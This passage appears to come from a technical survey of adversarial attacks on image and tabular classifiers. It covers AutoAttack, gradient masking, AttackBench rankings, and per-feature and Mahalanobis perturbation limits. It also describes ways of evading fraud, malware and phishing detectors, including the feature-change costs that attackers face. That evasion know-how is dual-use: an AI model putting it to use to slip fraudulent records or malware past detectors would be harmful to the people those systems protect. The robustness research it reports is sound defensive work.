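| Attacks run so far | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | Masked ResNet-18 |
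|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.0% | 65.6% |
| + targeted APGD | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 76.7% |
| + targeted FAB | 32.2% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 76.7% |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 86.3% |

On the WideResNet, FAB and Square Attack used 78% of the model passes and found no new adversarial examples. Melis and colleagues conclude that two APGD attacks are enough for models without gradient masking. But a tester may not know in advance whether a model masks its gradients, and Square Attack helps to find out. It is normally weaker than APGD. On a defended ImageNet model, for example, Liang and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 63.1% with Square Attack and 42.4% with APGD under ℓ2. If Square Attack succeeds where the gradient attacks fail, the gradients they use are suspect, and the RobustBench leaderboard flags such results.

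AutoAttack's default limit of 100 iterations often stops APGD and FAB runs early, and Liang and colleagues concluded that even their own much higher limits could be too low. The effect on robust accuracy seems to be small, though. APGD's loss can keep rising after the model has already misclassified the input, which doesn't change robust accuracy. When Liang and colleagues added the adversarial examples found by PyGRANSO to those found by APGD, robust accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points across five tests. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that doubling the limit to 200 for every component except Square Attack raised the success rate by only 0.02%. Stopping early matters more when estimating a robustness radius, because any further reduction in the perturbation improves the estimate.

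AutoAttack does not adapt to the defence, so it can still overestimate robustness. For example, its standard version would not average over 2,000 noisy copies of an image, which the repaired attack on k-winners-take-all did.

### A defence trained by reinforcement learning

In June 2026, Zou, Singelée and colleagues reported in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* that training image classifiers with reinforcement learning made them much harder to attack. Ordinary training gives the network the correct label of each image. In their method, the network guesses a label and receives a reward only if the guess is correct. Half the time, the guess is random, to encourage exploration.

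On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way had a clean accuracy of 88.50%, compared with 90.74% for ordinary training. Its robust accuracy under PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 7.0 and 250 steps was 55.77%, compared with 5.00% for ordinary training.

Zou and colleagues examined the gradients to explain the difference. During an attack on the ordinary network, successive gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8. On the reward-trained network the cosine was around −0.2, so the steps partly undid each other. The gradients were also much smaller, but this alone should not weaken the attack because PGD normalises its steps. A theorem in the paper links these properties to limits on how far a PGD run can raise the loss or lower the margin. The theorem applies only to the path PGD takes, so adversarial examples may still exist elsewhere in the permitted region.

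Three further tests show that such examples exist:

- **Transfer.** Perturbations computed on the ordinary network reduced the reward-trained network's accuracy to 8.29%. An attack with no access to the model's gradients was therefore far stronger than PGD with full access.
- **AutoAttack.** The reward-trained network's robust accuracy was 16.71% after APGD with cross-entropy and 11.96% after all four components. The ordinary network's figures were 15.42% and 11.60%, so the advantage almost disappeared.
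- **A different norm.** With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, PGD left 15.76% for the reward-trained network and 13.35% for the ordinary one.

The ℓ∞ results also set an upper bound on the ℓ2 results. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation within an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 has an ℓ2 size of at most 16/255 × √3,072, or about 3.48. An ℓ2 limit of 3.5 therefore also permits it. The next table compares the two tests of the reward-trained network.

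| ℓ2 limit | Robust accuracy under ℓ2 PGD | ℓ∞ limit that fits inside it | Robust accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 70.11% | 4/255 | 49.28% |
| 2.0 | 69.05% | 8/255 | 15.76% |
| 3.5 | 65.52% | 16/255 | 4.18% |
| 7.0 | 55.77% | 16/255 | 4.18% |

The true robust accuracy at an ℓ2 limit of 7.0 is thus at most 4.18%, and nearly all of the reported 55.77% is due to gradient masking. The ℓ2 attack was also weak against ordinary networks. An undefended, pretrained ResNet-18 kept a robust accuracy of 67.61%, whereas Pintor and colleagues reduced an undefended Wide-ResNet to 0% with perturbations of ℓ2 size at most 1.74. The code may have contributed to this weakness, since Zou and colleagues used PGD from CleverHans, one of the libraries that Pintor and colleagues had found to return the last point instead of the best.

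Combining reward-based and adversarial training gave a more durable benefit. After all four AutoAttack components, the network trained both ways had a robust accuracy of 32.41% on CIFAR-10, compared with 19.55% for ordinary adversarial training. Against perturbations transferred from the ordinary network, the figures were 30.88% and 9.53%. On CIFAR-100 and on 100 ImageNet classes, the advantage after AutoAttack was only about one point, and clean accuracy was 7 and 12 points lower, respectively.

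Even these results may be too high. Zou and colleagues' AutoAttack figures appear to be running totals, and Square Attack lowered them by 2 to 3 points on all four CIFAR-10 networks, but in the tests by Melis and colleagues it added nothing on models without masking. Zou and colleagues also give the AutoAttack limit as 7.0 without naming a norm, so the results are hard to compare with others. They did not try an adaptive attack designed for reward-trained networks, such as one that averages gradients over nearby inputs, and they acknowledge that one might reveal further weaknesses.

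### AttackBench: ranking the attacks

Papers that introduce attacks often compare them using different models, perturbation budgets and amounts of computation. AttackBench (Cinà et al., AAAI 2025) runs every attack on the same models, with a combined total of at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It keeps the smallest successful perturbation found within that limit, even if the attack's own code would have returned a worse one. It runs fixed-budget attacks inside a search over ε so that they can be compared with minimum-norm attacks.

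Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and a selection of them on four ImageNet models. They report 815 experiments, although their breakdown by dataset adds up to 650.

For each attack and model, they plot robust accuracy against ε and measure the area under the curve. A stronger attack lowers the curve sooner and leaves a smaller area. They also build a reference curve from the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. If ρ is the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ is the point where the reference curve reaches zero, the attack's optimality score is

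(ρε₀ − area for the attack) / (ρε₀ − area for the reference).

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly and that the smallest known perturbations are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Then ρ = 1, ε₀ = 0.4 and the reference area is 0.25. An attack that finds perturbations of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 has an area of 0.275, because the curve stops at 0.4. Its score is 0.125/0.15, or 83%. The overall score is the average across models.

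A score of 100% would mean that the attack matched the best known result on every image, but that result may still be larger than the true radius. The scores also depend on the most robust image, so differences of a point or two mean little. If the fourth image in the example needed a perturbation of 4 instead of 0.4, and the attack found nothing smaller than 4, the score would rise to 99% with no improvement on the other three.

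The leading attacks for each norm were:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 leader | Runner-up | ImageNet leader | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero, 99.8% | FMN, 87.5% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | ℓ1-APGD, 90.9% | APGD, 98.0% | PDPGD, 97.3% |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% | Targeted APGD, 98.1% |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | Targeted APGD, 99.2% | PDPGD and FMN, 98.2% |

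Only σ-zero has a clear lead. Nearly all the top attacks normalise the gradient, and none uses a fixed step size. Most shorten their steps as the search proceeds. Few use Adam or momentum.

The choice of library could matter more than the choice of attack. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% with its original code and about 26% with ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute the gap to ART's default of starting each run from five random points instead of one, which uses up the 2,000 passes before the search reaches small values of ε. Part of the gap may also come from the algorithm, since their tables list the higher score under ℓ1-APGD, which is designed for that norm, and the lower one under plain APGD. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original APGD code scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%. The original used cross-entropy loss by default, while the other used DLR loss.

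One of the CIFAR-10 models also shows that a larger budget can make an attack fail. It was trained with confidence-calibrated adversarial training, one of six defences that Pintor and colleagues tested with APGD at a budget of 8/255. They measured a robust accuracy of 90%, but APGD also failed on all ten images they tried without a budget, a clear warning sign. In AttackBench, APGD with a search over ε scored 99% on a model trained the same way, and the plotted robustness curve ends near 0.004, about an eighth of 8/255. This suggests that the 90% was mostly due to the attack failing. APGD's first step is twice the budget, so with a large budget it may have stepped over the adversarial examples close to the image.

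AttackBench covers only gradient attacks on image classifiers under uniform norms, and its rankings may not apply elsewhere. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2023), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, recombined the parts of known attacks into 576 variants and ranked them on seven datasets, four of them tabular. The rankings changed substantially between norms, especially between ℓ0 and ℓ∞. Under ℓ∞, they were almost the same on two network-intrusion datasets, but the CIFAR-10 rankings did not hold on any other dataset. Adversarial training changed the rankings too. The ten best ℓ2 attacks on an undefended digit classifier had a median rank of 445 on a defended one. Adam also did better than in AttackBench, winning about half of the significant comparisons between optimisers.

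Sheatsley and colleagues also used uniform norms, as did Melis and colleagues. None of these studies ranks attacks when some features can change more than others, so the strongest attack under a uniform limit may not be the strongest under non-uniform limits.

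## Deciding how much each feature may change

A uniform budget suits images because every pixel value has the same unit and a similar meaning. A loan application, by contrast, may contain an age in years, an income in dollars and a type of housing. An ℓ∞ limit of 5 would let the applicant change their age by up to five years but their income by only five dollars, and it has no clear meaning for housing. Rescaling fixes the units, but some features cannot change at all and others cannot change independently. For example, an applicant who claims 20 more years of employment may also have to claim to be older.

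Researchers have derived non-uniform limits from several kinds of information, and each choice implies a different view of what holds the attacker back.

### Ranges, masks and validity rules

The simplest remedy is to scale each limit to the feature's values. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025), an attack on tabular classifiers, lets each numerical feature change by at most 1/30 of its range. If incomes in the data span $300,000 and ages span 60 years, the limits are $10,000 and two years. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) applies the same idea to blocks of features, limiting the change in each block to 25% of its mean absolute value. However, scaling doesn't account for how hard each feature is to change. For example, an applicant can usually misstate their income more easily than their date of birth.

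A mask sets the limit to zero for features that the attacker cannot change. Erdemir and colleagues built one for Windows malware, using a dataset with 2,381 features per file. The attacks they wanted to resist add bytes to a program without altering what it does. This affects only the features that describe two histograms of byte values and the file's sections, so their mask froze all the others. Such a mask relies on knowing which features attacks can change, and a new attack may change features that earlier ones did not.

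Whether a feature is immutable also depends on the attacker. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) lists account age and date of birth as immutable, and treats self-reported income and device details as open to manipulation. But Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, assume that someone running Twitter bots can buy older accounts.

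Masks are one of four types of validity rule that *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses to describe possible records. The others are lower and upper bounds, data types (a count must be a whole number) and relationships between features (if all the links on a web page are empty, none can lead to other sites).

Writing such rules by hand takes expertise, so Ben-Tov and colleagues mined them from data. On a bank-marketing dataset, the 5,000 rules they chose caught 75.1% of the records they had deliberately made invalid, but 11.7% of genuine test records also broke at least one rule. Adding rules catches more invalid records but also rejects more genuine ones.

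### What a change costs the attacker

Kireev and colleagues argue that closeness is the wrong constraint for tabular data. If a fraudster changes a transaction from $200 to $2,000, or switches from an Android phone to an iPhone, it hardly matters whether the change is "imperceptible". What matters is whether the fraudster can afford it. They therefore limit the total cost:

c₁(x₁, x₁ + δ₁) + … + c_d(x_d, x_d + δ_d) ≤ ε

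Here c_i is the price of changing feature i from its old value to its new one, and ε is a budget, in money, shared by all features. Increasing a feature may cost more than decreasing it, and changing a category can have a price even though the change has no numerical size.

They estimated prices partly from darknet markets and partly from hypothetical scenarios:

| Task | Feature | Estimated cost of a change |
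|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | Device type | $0.10 |
| Payment fraud | Email domain | $0.20 |
| Payment fraud | Type of payment card | $20 |
| Home loan | Hour of the application | $0.10 |
| Home loan | Income | $1 per extra dollar |
| Home loan | Car ownership | $100 |
| Home loan | Level of education | $1,000 |

The cost of a change need not be proportional to its size. For example, a borrower can raise their credit score by paying to share the account of someone with a higher score. Kireev and colleagues assume that each such deal costs $10,000 and halves the gap between the borrower's score and the maximum of 1. Raising the score from x to x′ then costs $10,000 × log₂[(1 − x)/(1 − x′)], so an increase from 0.5 to 0.75 costs $10,000, as does an increase from 0.9 to 0.95.

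The attack searches greedily for the change that improves the classifier's score most per dollar. Averaged over three types of model, it succeeded on 45.3% of attempts in the payment-fraud data with a budget of $10 and 56.6% with $30. Since a new card costs $20, the $10 attacks can only have changed the device and the email domain, which costs no more than 30 cents. The median attack cost no more than the cheapest possible one, although a few cost over 100 times as much.

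Cheap features like these limit what any defence can achieve. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) proves a simple version of this. If the cheapest change to a single feature can disguise half of all phishing pages, the median cost of evasion cannot exceed the cost of that change. The defender must then make the feature harder to manipulate or stop using it. When Kireev and colleagues blanked out every feature that their attacker could change, accuracy fell only from 77.5% to 77.3% on Twitter bots, but from 75.5% to 68.5% on payment fraud.

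The budget can also differ between inputs because an attacker earns more from some successes than from others. An attacker who gains g(x) from a success and wants a profit of at least τ can spend up to ε(x) = g(x) − τ. On the Twitter data, where the number of followers stood for the gain, the success rate was 80.2% with a flat budget of $1,000, but 21.6% when the cost of each attack could not exceed its gain. On the payment fraud data, where the gain was the transaction amount, the success rate under this limit was almost the same as with a flat budget of $30.

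An attacker's costs are hard to know, but Kireev and colleagues point out that a defender needs only a lower bound on them, because a model that withstands an attack at a low price also withstands it at a higher one. If the bound is far too low, however, the defender guards against changes nobody could afford. Kireev and colleagues avoided features that depend on one another, so their prices do not include, for example, the expense of keeping a set of forged documents consistent.

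### Keeping to the patterns in the data

Where prices are unknown, the data show which features usually move together. The Mahalanobis distance uses their covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. The limit is

√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ≤ ε.

Suppose income and credit limit, both rescaled to a variance of 1, have a correlation of 0.8. Raising both by 1 gives a Mahalanobis distance of 1.05, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives 3.16. The ℓ2 size is 1.41 in both cases. A limit on Mahalanobis distance therefore lets the attacker go three times as far when the two features change together, as they tend to in the data.

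Erdemir and colleagues computed Σ either from all the training data or only from the class that the attacker wants to imitate, such as legitimate files. The second choice permits larger changes in the directions in which legitimate files vary. Either way, the limit describes an attacker who wants the change to look statistically ordinary, but it does not guarantee that the changed record is possible. Covariance captures only linear relationships, and it restricts unusual combinations without ruling them out. The distance also depends only on the change, so adding $10,000 counts the same for a typical income as for one that is already the highest in the data.

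*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) captures more complicated patterns with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses records and reconstructs them. The attack perturbs the compressed version, and the paper's "in-distribution success rate" counts only adversarial examples that remain statistically indistinguishable from the data. This still measures resemblance to existing records, which may have little to do with what the attacker can forge.

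### What a person would notice in an image

For images, the limits can reflect what people notice. Noise is easier to see in a clear sky than in grass, so Croce and Hein's σ-map (2019) sets each pixel's limit according to local contrast. In each colour channel, they compute the standard deviation of the pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, do the same vertically, and use the square root of the smaller result. At a vertical edge, the values might be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 across the edge but 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 along it. The smaller standard deviation is zero, so the pixel cannot change, which keeps noise off the edge.

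A limit on learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) applies to the whole image rather than to each pixel. LPIPS passes the original and perturbed images through a trained network, compares the normalised activations in several layers, and adds up the weighted squared differences. Researchers fitted the weights to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked more like an original. An attacker working within an LPIPS limit can make large pixel changes if the network's activations stay similar. Because LPIPS is itself a neural network, an optimiser may find an image that scores as similar but looks different to a person.

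### Should important features have larger or smaller limits?

Few people can glance at a row of numbers and see that someone has altered it. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, assume instead that an expert reviews the record and checks the most important features most carefully. A loan officer would question a suspicious income sooner than a suspicious number of pets. Their attack, LowProFool, therefore makes important features costly to change:

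minimise loss(x + δ, t) + λ‖v ⊙ δ‖₂ over δ

Here t is the label the attacker wants, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each v_i is proportional to the absolute correlation between feature i and the label. This correlation is a substitute for the expert's opinion.

Erdemir and colleagues use the same correlations in the opposite way, giving important features larger limits. As an alternative measure of importance, they use Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution to the model's output over the different orders of adding the features.

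In the linear example, suppose the three features have correlations of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 with the label, and both rules give the second feature an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2.

| Rule | Limits | Largest fall in the margin | Margin left, from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features may change more | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.05 | −0.05 |
| Important features may change less | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The same model fails under the first rule and withstands every permitted change under the second.

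LowProFool's weights model an attacker who avoids important features for fear of inspection. Erdemir and colleagues' weights model an attacker who makes large changes where they affect the decision most, and a defender who wants to be ready for them. The first assumption is reasonable if a person reviews each application, but an attacker facing an automated filter that nobody checks has no reason to avoid important features. Importance does not measure how hard a feature is to change under either scheme, since a highly predictive feature may be trivial to fake. Kireev and colleagues treat LowProFool's weights as a special case of attack costs, in which the cost of changing a feature depends on its importance.

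*Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) uses importance to guide how the attack distributes its shared budget, but not to set the local caps, which come from a map generated independently of the model. A new estimate of importance therefore changes the search without changing which attacks are permitted.

The evidence for LowProFool's assumption is weak. On four credit datasets, it succeeded on 86% to 97% of records, compared with almost 100% for DeepFool. On the German Credit data, its average perturbation was larger than DeepFool's in plain ℓ2 size (0.344 against 0.210) but smaller after weighting by importance (0.039 against 0.076). The second result is unsurprising because LowProFool minimises the weighted size, and Ballet and colleagues did not test whether experts overlooked the changes. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) used several other numerical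 measures and found LowProFool easier to notice than DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, the other two attacks without a fixed budget.

### Attacks that must produce valid records

LowProFool did far worse when Simonetto and colleagues required valid records. Across five types of neural network and four datasets, it found valid adversarial examples for only three records, while their own gradient attack, CAPGD, found them for more than 6,700. LowProFool cannot enforce relationships between features, so the comparison shows that validity rules matter but does not settle the dispute over weights.

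CAPGD adapts Auto-PGD, which uses momentum and shrinking steps, to tabular data. For each broken rule, it subtracts a penalty from the loss. After every step, it also recalculates any feature that a rule defines in terms of others, such as one that must equal the sum of two others. The attack runs once from the original record and once from a random point.

The constrained adaptive attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then applies a slower genetic search, MOEVA, to the records on which CAPGD failed. MOEVA keeps a population of altered records and looks for ones that fool the model, stay close to the original and obey the rules. CPGD is an earlier gradient attack that uses the same kind of penalty as CAPGD but a fixed step-size schedule. The table gives robust accuracy for two networks, TabNet and STG, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Simonetto and colleagues attacked only the class that an attacker would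 want to disguise, and counted invalid results as failed attacks.

| Dataset | TabNet, no attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | STG, no attack | STG, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 93.4% | 88.5% | 19.3% | 17.5% | 11.0% | 93.3% | 58.0% |
| Loan applications | 67.4% | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 66.4% | 53.6% |
| Botnet traffic | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
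| Intensive-care survival | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 77.6% | 63.8% |

On the loan data, CAA succeeded on more than 99% of the applications that TabNet had classified correctly. On the botnet data, which has 360 rules, CAPGD failed entirely, but MOEVA caused TabNet to misclassify every time. Two other networks looked fairly robust on that dataset when MOEVA ran for 100 iterations. When Simonetto and colleagues raised the number to 1,000, the robust accuracy of both networks fell to zero, while STG remained robust.

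*TabularBench* (2024), by the same researchers, extended these tests to more than 200 models and found that clean accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. On the loan data, five ordinarily trained networks had clean accuracies between 66.4% and 69.5%, but their robust accuracies ranged from 0% to 53.6%. Among ordinarily trained models, robustness to attacks that ignored the validity rules was also unrelated to robustness to attacks that obeyed them, so choosing a model with an image-style test could lead to a poor choice.

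Later attacks mainly make the results more valid. On loan data from TabularBench, *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) reports an attack that fools the network as often as existing methods but breaks the rules less. Ben-Tov and colleagues adapt each step to the feature's range, round whole-number features and switch categories as a unit. They then repeat the attack, freezing the least useful feature each time. Finally, a logic solver adjusts some features until the record satisfies rules learned from the data. On phishing data, with rules learned by an older method, 87.6% of their results both fooled the model and obeyed the rules, compared with at most 60% in the earlier work that introduced that test.

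*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) adapted HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack to respect the rules, and found that the extra step added little time. Both attacks need only the model's predicted labels. Unconstrained HopSkipJump badly distorted the distribution of a feature that records a person's state, while the constrained version kept it realistic.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applied CAPGD and CAA to tabular foundation models, which are pretrained to make predictions on new tables. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), however, still used a single ℓ∞ limit, treated every feature as changeable and enforced no relationships between features. *FraudBench* (2026) finds that TabularBench leaves out the decision-tree models common in fraud detection and does not allow for attackers with different capabilities.

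### Whether a real attacker could make the change

All these attacks alter a list of features, but a criminal has to alter a program, a web page or an account. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) describes the lists as belonging to the feature space and the real objects to the problem space. *REPLICANT* (2026) explains that extracting features from a program discards information, so an attacker cannot simply reverse the process. Changes to a real object can also have side effects. Code inserted to alter one feature usually alters several others.

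The main objection to feature-space limits is that they may permit changes nobody can make. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that edits to a real program cannot reach some parts of the feature space. *Phantomware* (2026) shows that a malware file may have no evasive version, because every variant that preserves its function may still trigger the detector. Even so, a feature-space attack on that file could succeed.

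The opposite error is more dangerous for a defender. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, trained malware detectors on feature-space attacks and tested them against AIMED, which modifies actual programs. The training didn't noticeably help, even when the attacks obeyed validity rules or had four times the budget. The feature-space attacks had changed either a few features or nearly all of them, while AIMED changed features in different directions and could produce examples much closer to the originals. On TabularBench's malware dataset, which comes from the same group, ordinarily trained models kept robust accuracies of 93% to 97% under CAA, but those figures are weak evidence of robustness to attacks that edit actual files.

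Adversarial training works better when the limits reflect what real attacks do. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) studied detectors that examine the structure of PDF files. Training them on feature-space attacks did not protect them well enough against EvadeML, which edits real PDFs. The training became effective once the feature-space attacks could no longer change the features that tend to stay the same when attackers edit malicious PDFs. The retrained detectors also withstood some real attacks that did alter those features, so the choice of which features to hold fixed did not have to be perfect.

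Ben-Tov and colleagues tested their limits on 11 real phishing pages. They edited the pages by hand, guided by the altered features, and up to about 55% evaded the detector while looking the same. Restricting the number of changed features helped because the edits were simpler and less likely to conflict. Adding the mined rules did not help further because the rules had missed subtle dependencies between different proportions of links. With only 11 pages, the success rate is a rough estimate, but the test shows that some feature-space attacks correspond to changes a person can make.

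*How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) concludes that defenders should train on all the changes that are feasible in real files and only those, and warns that training on unrealistic attacks can make a model more vulnerable. Training this way requires working malware samples and tools to modify them. Many defenders have only extracted features, as in the Windows malware dataset that Erdemir and colleagues used. These defenders can use non-uniform limits as a practical substitute. Covariance-based limits improved Erdemir and colleagues' detection of real PDFs altered by EvadeML, even though the limits were set without knowledge of that attack.

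## Computing the attack when limits differ between features

Handling unequal limits is mostly a matter of changing units. If one feature may change by up to 0.45 and another by up to 0.15, the attacker can measure each change as a fraction of its own limit. Both fractions must then lie between −1 and 1, so the limit is uniform again. A similar conversion handles limits on combinations of features. The risk is converting only part of the attack, so that the projection enforces the new limits but the step is still computed for the old ones.

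### A separate limit for each feature

Suppose feature i may change by at most ε_i, whatever the other features do. As under a uniform ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can maximise the predicted gain g·δ one feature at a time:

δ_i = ε_i·sign(g_i), for a total gain of ε₁|g₁| + … + ε_d|g_d|.

With equal limits, this is the fast gradient sign method. Projection can also be done one feature at a time. The squared distance between two perturbations is a sum with one term per feature, so clipping each δ_i to [−ε_i, ε_i] gives the nearest permitted perturbation.

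In the linear example, the margin starts at 1 and its gradient is (2, −1, 0.5). Each of the three sets of limits below has a mean of 0.25.

| Limits | Best δ | Fall in the margin | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25) | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 0.45, 0.15, 0.15 | (−0.45, 0.15, −0.15) | 1.125 | −0.125 |
| 0.10, 0.30, 0.35 | (−0.10, 0.30, −0.35) | 0.675 | 0.325 |

The attack succeeds only under the second set of limits, because that set allows the largest change to the feature with the largest weight. No change permitted by the other two sets alters the prediction.

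An iterative attack needs steps proportional to each feature's limit. With limits of $10,000 on income and two years on age, steps of one unit would reach the age limit after two steps but the income limit only after 10,000. Smaller differences between limits also matter when the attack runs for only a few steps. Under the limits (0.45, 0.15, 0.15), five steps of 0.05 per feature, starting from zero, lead to (−0.25, 0.15, −0.15) and a margin of 0.275. Five steps of (0.09, 0.03, 0.03), which have the same mean size, reach the best corner and fool the model.

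Projected gradient descent (PGD) with separate limits therefore runs as follows, where feature i has valid values from l_i to h_i:

1. **Start.** Draw each δ_i uniformly between −ε_i and ε_i, then clip x + δ to the valid range.
2. **Gradient.** Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ.
3. **Step.** Add aε_i·sign(g_i) to each δ_i, using the same fraction a for every feature.
4. **Clip.** Clip δ_i to between max(−ε_i, l_i − x_i) and min(ε_i, h_i − x_i).
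5. **Repetition.** Repeat steps 2 to 4, restart from new random points, and keep any perturbation that changes the prediction.

Liang and colleagues prove that a combined clip like the one in step 4 is the exact projection when all features have the same limit. Their proof treats each feature separately, so it also holds when the limits differ.

TabPGD, the gradient stage of the tabular attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues, follows this pattern and scales both its limits and its steps to each feature's range. *Raw-Curve Quantum Fingerprints* (2026), a study of device authentication, scales its limits by standard deviations instead.

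The fraction a must suit the number of steps, because crossing the permitted interval from one edge to the other takes 2/a steps. Ben-Tov and colleagues used steps of one hundredth of the limit and 100 iterations, so a feature that starts at the wrong edge gets only about halfway across. If the gradient's signs never changed, a continuous feature would end, on average, at three quarters of its limit. For whole-number features, rounding after every step can undo the change. At these settings, for example, an age with a range of 60 years would move by only 0.02 years per step. A program can avoid this by keeping the unrounded value between steps.

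### Limits on combinations of features

The general limit ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε also covers features that tend to move together. If Ω has an inverse, the attacker can define u = Ωδ and search over u, which has the uniform limit ‖u‖ ≤ ε. Since δ = Ω⁻¹u, the predicted gain becomes

g·δ = g·(Ω⁻¹u) = (Ω⁻ᵀg)·u,

where Ω⁻ᵀ is the inverse of Ω with its rows and columns swapped. The vector Ω⁻ᵀg is the gradient in the new units, so the largest gain is ε times its dual norm, ε‖Ω⁻ᵀg‖\*.

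Under ℓ2, the best u points along Ω⁻ᵀg. Converting back with δ = Ω⁻¹u gives

δ = εM⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g), where M = ΩᵀΩ.

If Ω is diagonal, multiplying by M⁻¹ divides each g_i by the square of Ω_ii. Suppose Ω = diag(1, 2, 4) and ε = 0.5 in the linear example. The loss gradient points along (−2, 1, −0.5), and multiplying by M⁻¹ gives (−2, 0.25, −0.031). The best perturbation is (−0.484, 0.061, −0.008), which lowers the margin by 1.033, just enough to change the prediction.

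The permitted region here is an ellipsoid. Feature i can change by as much as ε/Ω_ii only if no other feature changes, whereas separate limits would let every feature change by its maximum at once. Separate limits of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 would allow a fall of 1.313.

For a Mahalanobis limit with covariance matrix Σ, M is Σ⁻¹ and the step follows Σg, so the attacker can compute the direction without inverting a matrix. For example, if two features have variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the step follows (g₁ + 0.8g₂, 0.8g₁ + g₂).

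| Gradient | Best δ under the Mahalanobis limit | Gain | Gain under ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.95ε, 0.95ε) | 1.90ε | 1.41ε |
| (1, −1) | (0.32ε, −0.32ε) | 0.63ε | 1.41ε |
| (1, 0) | (ε, 0.8ε) | ε | ε |

In the last row, the step changes the second feature even though the loss does not depend on it. Raising the first feature alone would use up the budget at 0.6ε, because an increase in the first without the second is unusual in the data. Raising both is more typical, so the first feature can increase further within the same budget.

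### Transposes and frozen features

If M = UᵀU, then Ω should be U, because the squared length of Uδ is δᵀMδ. Erdemir and colleagues instead set Ω = Uᵀ, which gives δᵀUUᵀδ, and this generally differs from δᵀMδ. In the two-feature example, the intended limit lets either feature move alone by up to 0.6ε. If U is the upper-triangular factor of M, using Uᵀ changes these limits to 0.47ε and ε, even though the two features have the same variance.

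This may be only a notational error. Many numerical libraries return a lower-triangular factor L with M = LLᵀ, in which case Ω = Lᵀ is correct. Using a symmetric square root also avoids the problem, as in *Robust Linear Regression* (2023), which writes the norm as ‖B^(1/2)δ‖₂.

*Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) makes a related error in the formula for the largest gain, which it gives as ε‖Ω⁻¹g‖\*, without the transpose. The derivation replaces g·δ with the product of Ωδ and Ω⁻¹g, and the two are equal for every δ only if Ω is symmetric. For the gradient (1, 1) and the upper-triangular Ω above, the formula gives 1.72ε, but an attacker can achieve 1.90ε. Weights on individual features cause no error, because they make Ω diagonal and therefore symmetric.

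To keep some malware features fixed, Erdemir and colleagues describe a mask matrix with ones on the diagonal for changeable features and zeros for the rest. In the constraint ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, however, a zero removes the limit on a feature instead of preventing it from changing. They also write that they perturbed only the changeable features, so the mask presumably acted on the perturbation. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes an attack that multiplies the gradient by a binary matrix at each iteration, so that a zero keeps a feature fixed.

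When features are correlated, masking the gradient may not keep frozen features fixed, because multiplying by Σ can reintroduce changes to them. The attacker should delete the frozen features' rows and columns from M before computing the step. Deleting them from Σ instead gives the wrong limits. With the second feature frozen in the example above, the first may move by 0.6ε, but the remaining entry of Σ would give a limit of ε.

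### Rescaling and projection

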